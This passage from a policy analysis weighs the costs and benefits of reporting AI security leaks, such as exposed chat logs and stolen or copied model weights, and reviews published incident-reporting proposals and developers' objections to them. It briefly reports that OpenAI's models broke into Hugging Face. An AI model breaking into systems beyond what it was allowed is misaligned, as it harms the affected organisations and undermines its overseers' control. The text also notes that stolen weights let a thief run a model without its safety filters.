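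Pasted passwords and access keys should also get a higher p than other text if the thief came to steal access, as the Fireworks intruders apparently did, according to Infobae. Cancelling a key prevents almost all of the later loss without anyone having to read an email first, so m is close to 1.

For the open log store, p must include the chance that somebody found the server. If that chance is 30 per cent, and a finder would misuse a given person's chats 2 per cent of the time, notice of a possible $5,000 loss is worth $7.50. Notice is worth its cost whenever the chance of discovery is above 8 per cent. Without access records, the company can't prove that the chance is lower, so a presumption of breach gives the right answer over a wide range of guesses about discovery. If the possible loss were $200, notice wouldn't be worth its cost even if somebody had certainly found the server.

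The rule can help legislators decide which categories of leak to cover. It would be a poor test for companies to apply after each leak. They bear the cost of the notice while users bear the loss, so companies would tend to underestimate any uncertain figure.

### The same rule for weights

A confidential report to a government on the copied frontier weights goes to one recipient and has a large fixed benefit. If the theft has a 1 per cent chance of leading to $1 billion of harm, and the report reduces that expected harm by 5 per cent, the report is worth $500,000. If it takes 100 hours of engineers' and lawyers' time at $200 an hour, it costs $20,000.

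If any one of the three figures is ten times too high, the report is still worth $50,000 and the conclusion holds. If two are ten times too high, the report is worth $5,000, which is less than it costs. We can't use past cases to settle which figures are right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025.

The rule so far leaves out the risk that the report leaks and alerts the thief. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of that, and that an alerted thief is more likely to use the copy quickly, which raises the chance of the $1 billion harm from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The expected cost of this risk is $500,000, which equals the benefit of the report. A higher estimate of the harm would raise the cost and the benefit in proportion, so they would still be equal. Whether the report does more good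 than damage therefore depends on how useful it is to the officials who receive it and how well they keep it secret. If the chance of a leak is 1 per cent, the expected cost falls to $50,000, a tenth of the benefit.

A public announcement would certainly alert the thief, which on the same figures would add $5 million of expected harm. Unless the thief had already posted the weights online, the announcement would reduce total expected harm only if it cut the original risk by more than half.

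For the failed theft, suppose there is a one in ten chance that the same group uses its method successfully on another developer, followed by the same 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion harm. A warning that cuts this risk by 5 per cent is worth $50,000, and one that lets other developers fix the weakness before they are attacked could be worth several times as much. The result depends heavily on how "credible" is defined. A routine phishing email might have one chance in a million of leading to such a harm, which makes a report on it worth $50, less than a morning of an official's time costs.

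Suppose the theft of the weaker weights is a hundredth as likely to cause harm as the earlier theft, because better models are free to download. A report is then worth $5,000, which is less than it costs. A long assessment of what the stolen model can do would not be worth its cost, but a short account of how the intruder got in would be, because it is about as valuable as a warning about the failed theft.

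### Published proposals for incident thresholds

Researchers have proposed several thresholds since 2025, mostly for AI incidents in general. The researchers agree more about the copied frontier weights than about any leak of conversations.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed set of criteria. It sorts incidents into those that need international coordination (called escalation), those that need only an alert to share information, and those that need neither. A theft of weights goes straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report a single case of smallpox. The case of the copied frontier weights would therefore be escalated, and apparently so would the case of the weaker weights, since the criterion doesn't include a model's ability.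 The failed theft could lead to an alert if it revealed a weakness that other developers share.

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten real incidents. None was a theft of weights, so the exercise didn't test how well the criterion for weight theft works. One incident resembled the open log store. Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. The criteria produced an alert for that incident, so they might also produce one for the open log store and the nameless transcripts.

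The leak of mental-health chats would probably not trigger disclosure. Gomez and colleagues found that psychological distress and loss of dignity don't fit existing severity scales, and they suggest counting harm as more severe when it falls on vulnerable people. They rejected the number of people affected as a separate criterion and treat it as part of severity. They praise DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in the financial sector, for combining several measurable thresholds, such as more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients. The 300 chats would pass the 10 per cent threshold only at a company with fewer than 3,000 users.

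Their criticism of SB 53 supports reporting before harm, though they misquote its injury condition as including property damage. They justify early escalation when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and when nobody can see both the risk and the resulting harm. A theft with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would fail their probability test, but the cost rule still favours reporting it. When the possible harm is this large, a much lower probability should be enough.

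*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would require a developer to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk. The developer would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakens a claim in that argument. If the developer argued that its model was safe because filters block dangerous requests, the theft of the weights would weaken the claim, since a thief can run the model without the filters. A failed theft might weaken a claim that nobody can reach the weights. The theft of the weaker model would probably leave its case intact.

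This design's main weakness is that developers write the claims. Ortega recognises that they would have an incentive to make as few as possible, and suggests that a government body review the cases. The proposal also requires a case only before public release, so the theft of the frontier weights might not trigger any duty if the model was unreleased. Ortega's strongest evidence is from nuclear power. In 2024 an American utility notified its regulator because a backup containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. A failed theft is a similar warning.

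After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that developers should have to report model theft even when it has harmed nobody. In general, they would require a report when it is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. The copied frontier weights clearly qualify. The failed theft and the weaker weights probably do as well, because both reveal a security failure. Most reports would not be urgent. They suggest a simple notice while the developer is still dealing with the incident and a fuller account later, and they would let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

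This principle is sensible but hard to enforce, since a developer could argue that a given theft taught nobody anything new. Arnold and Llerena, like the AI Incident Reporting Act, would let an agency refine the list by regulation. If the Commerce Department had designated the developer's newest model, the House text of the bill would require the developer to report the copied frontier weights and the failed theft, but probably not the weaker weights.

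CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants mandatory, voluntary and public reporting channels, and an independent agency to investigate incidents. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, CSET's researchers would make all incidents reportable regardless of severity, along with near misses. The failed theft would be included if an attack on an AI developer counts as an AI incident. The Federation of American Scientists has urged Congress to set up a government system because it considers the existing public databases too limited in scope and reliability for officials to depend on.

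Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care. They exclude attacks on AI systems, so they don't judge the six leaks, but their findings are relevant to the designs. They found that thresholds must not be so low that reports overwhelm the recipient, and that vague thresholds help companies avoid reporting. In one investigation of car defects, a manufacturer denied that the problems concerned safety and later recalled cars for them. A company that applies its own harm test to leaked conversations could similarly argue that a leak did too little harm to report.

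### Objections from developers and civil society

One objection to reporting incidents that caused no harm is the burden on companies and on the officials who read the reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe this as part of a continuing debate. Near misses are the main worry because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a health care estimate that they occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If 20 frontier developers each lost a model's weights once a decade, that ratio would imply 600 near misses a year, or about 12 a week. A small office could read that many, though the ratio may be quite different for attacks on computer systems.

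Europe's duty to report near misses could produce few reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the EU Code of Practice leaves the developer to judge whether a near miss seriously undermines its earlier case that the model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office would then first hear of it through an updated safety document, not an incident report. A developer that regards a failed theft as proof that its defences work would not have to send anything.

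Developers also fear that reports will expose trade secrets or be used against them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting AI agent incidents, notes that worries about intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, as they have in biological weapons control. As a remedy, it points to the EU's aviation rules, which make reporting mandatory, remove identifying details and don't punish people for honest mistakes. India has also proposed a national AI incident database where reports carry no threat of a penalty. Removing identifying details would protect frontier developers less because there are so few of them.

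Some of the industry's objections are private. The White House shared a draft of its AI framework with selected companies, which sent back edits, and the final version it presented in August included no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This doesn't show that the companies removed such a process, but outsiders can't see which thresholds companies opposed or answer their reasons.

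Critics outside the industry object that developers decide too much for themselves. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed the leading American developers in 2025, it found no public information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute it had internal plans for responding to safety incidents. Four of the five had also agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information on threats such as unauthorised access to frontier models. A developer could use that agreement to warn the others about a failed theft, but the institute found the details of its use unclear, and no government has a right to the information.

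Confidential reporting draws criticism too. Arnold and Llerena argue that public analysis of the Hugging Face break-in was valuable because outside experts, including employees of rival companies, asked questions that officials might have missed. This argument works well for an attack that has ended, but less well while officials are still searching for stolen weights.

Some developers would prefer a voluntary system to any of these designs. The best example in its favour is NASA's aviation scheme, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. NASA's similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, according to Wei and Heim. They doubt that AI developers would behave more like airlines, since competition already makes developers reluctant to share technical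 details. A voluntary channel might still bring in reports of failed thefts, which embarrass a developer less than successful ones. It is least likely to work for the copied frontier weights, because the developer has the most to lose by reporting and may be the only one who knows they were copied.
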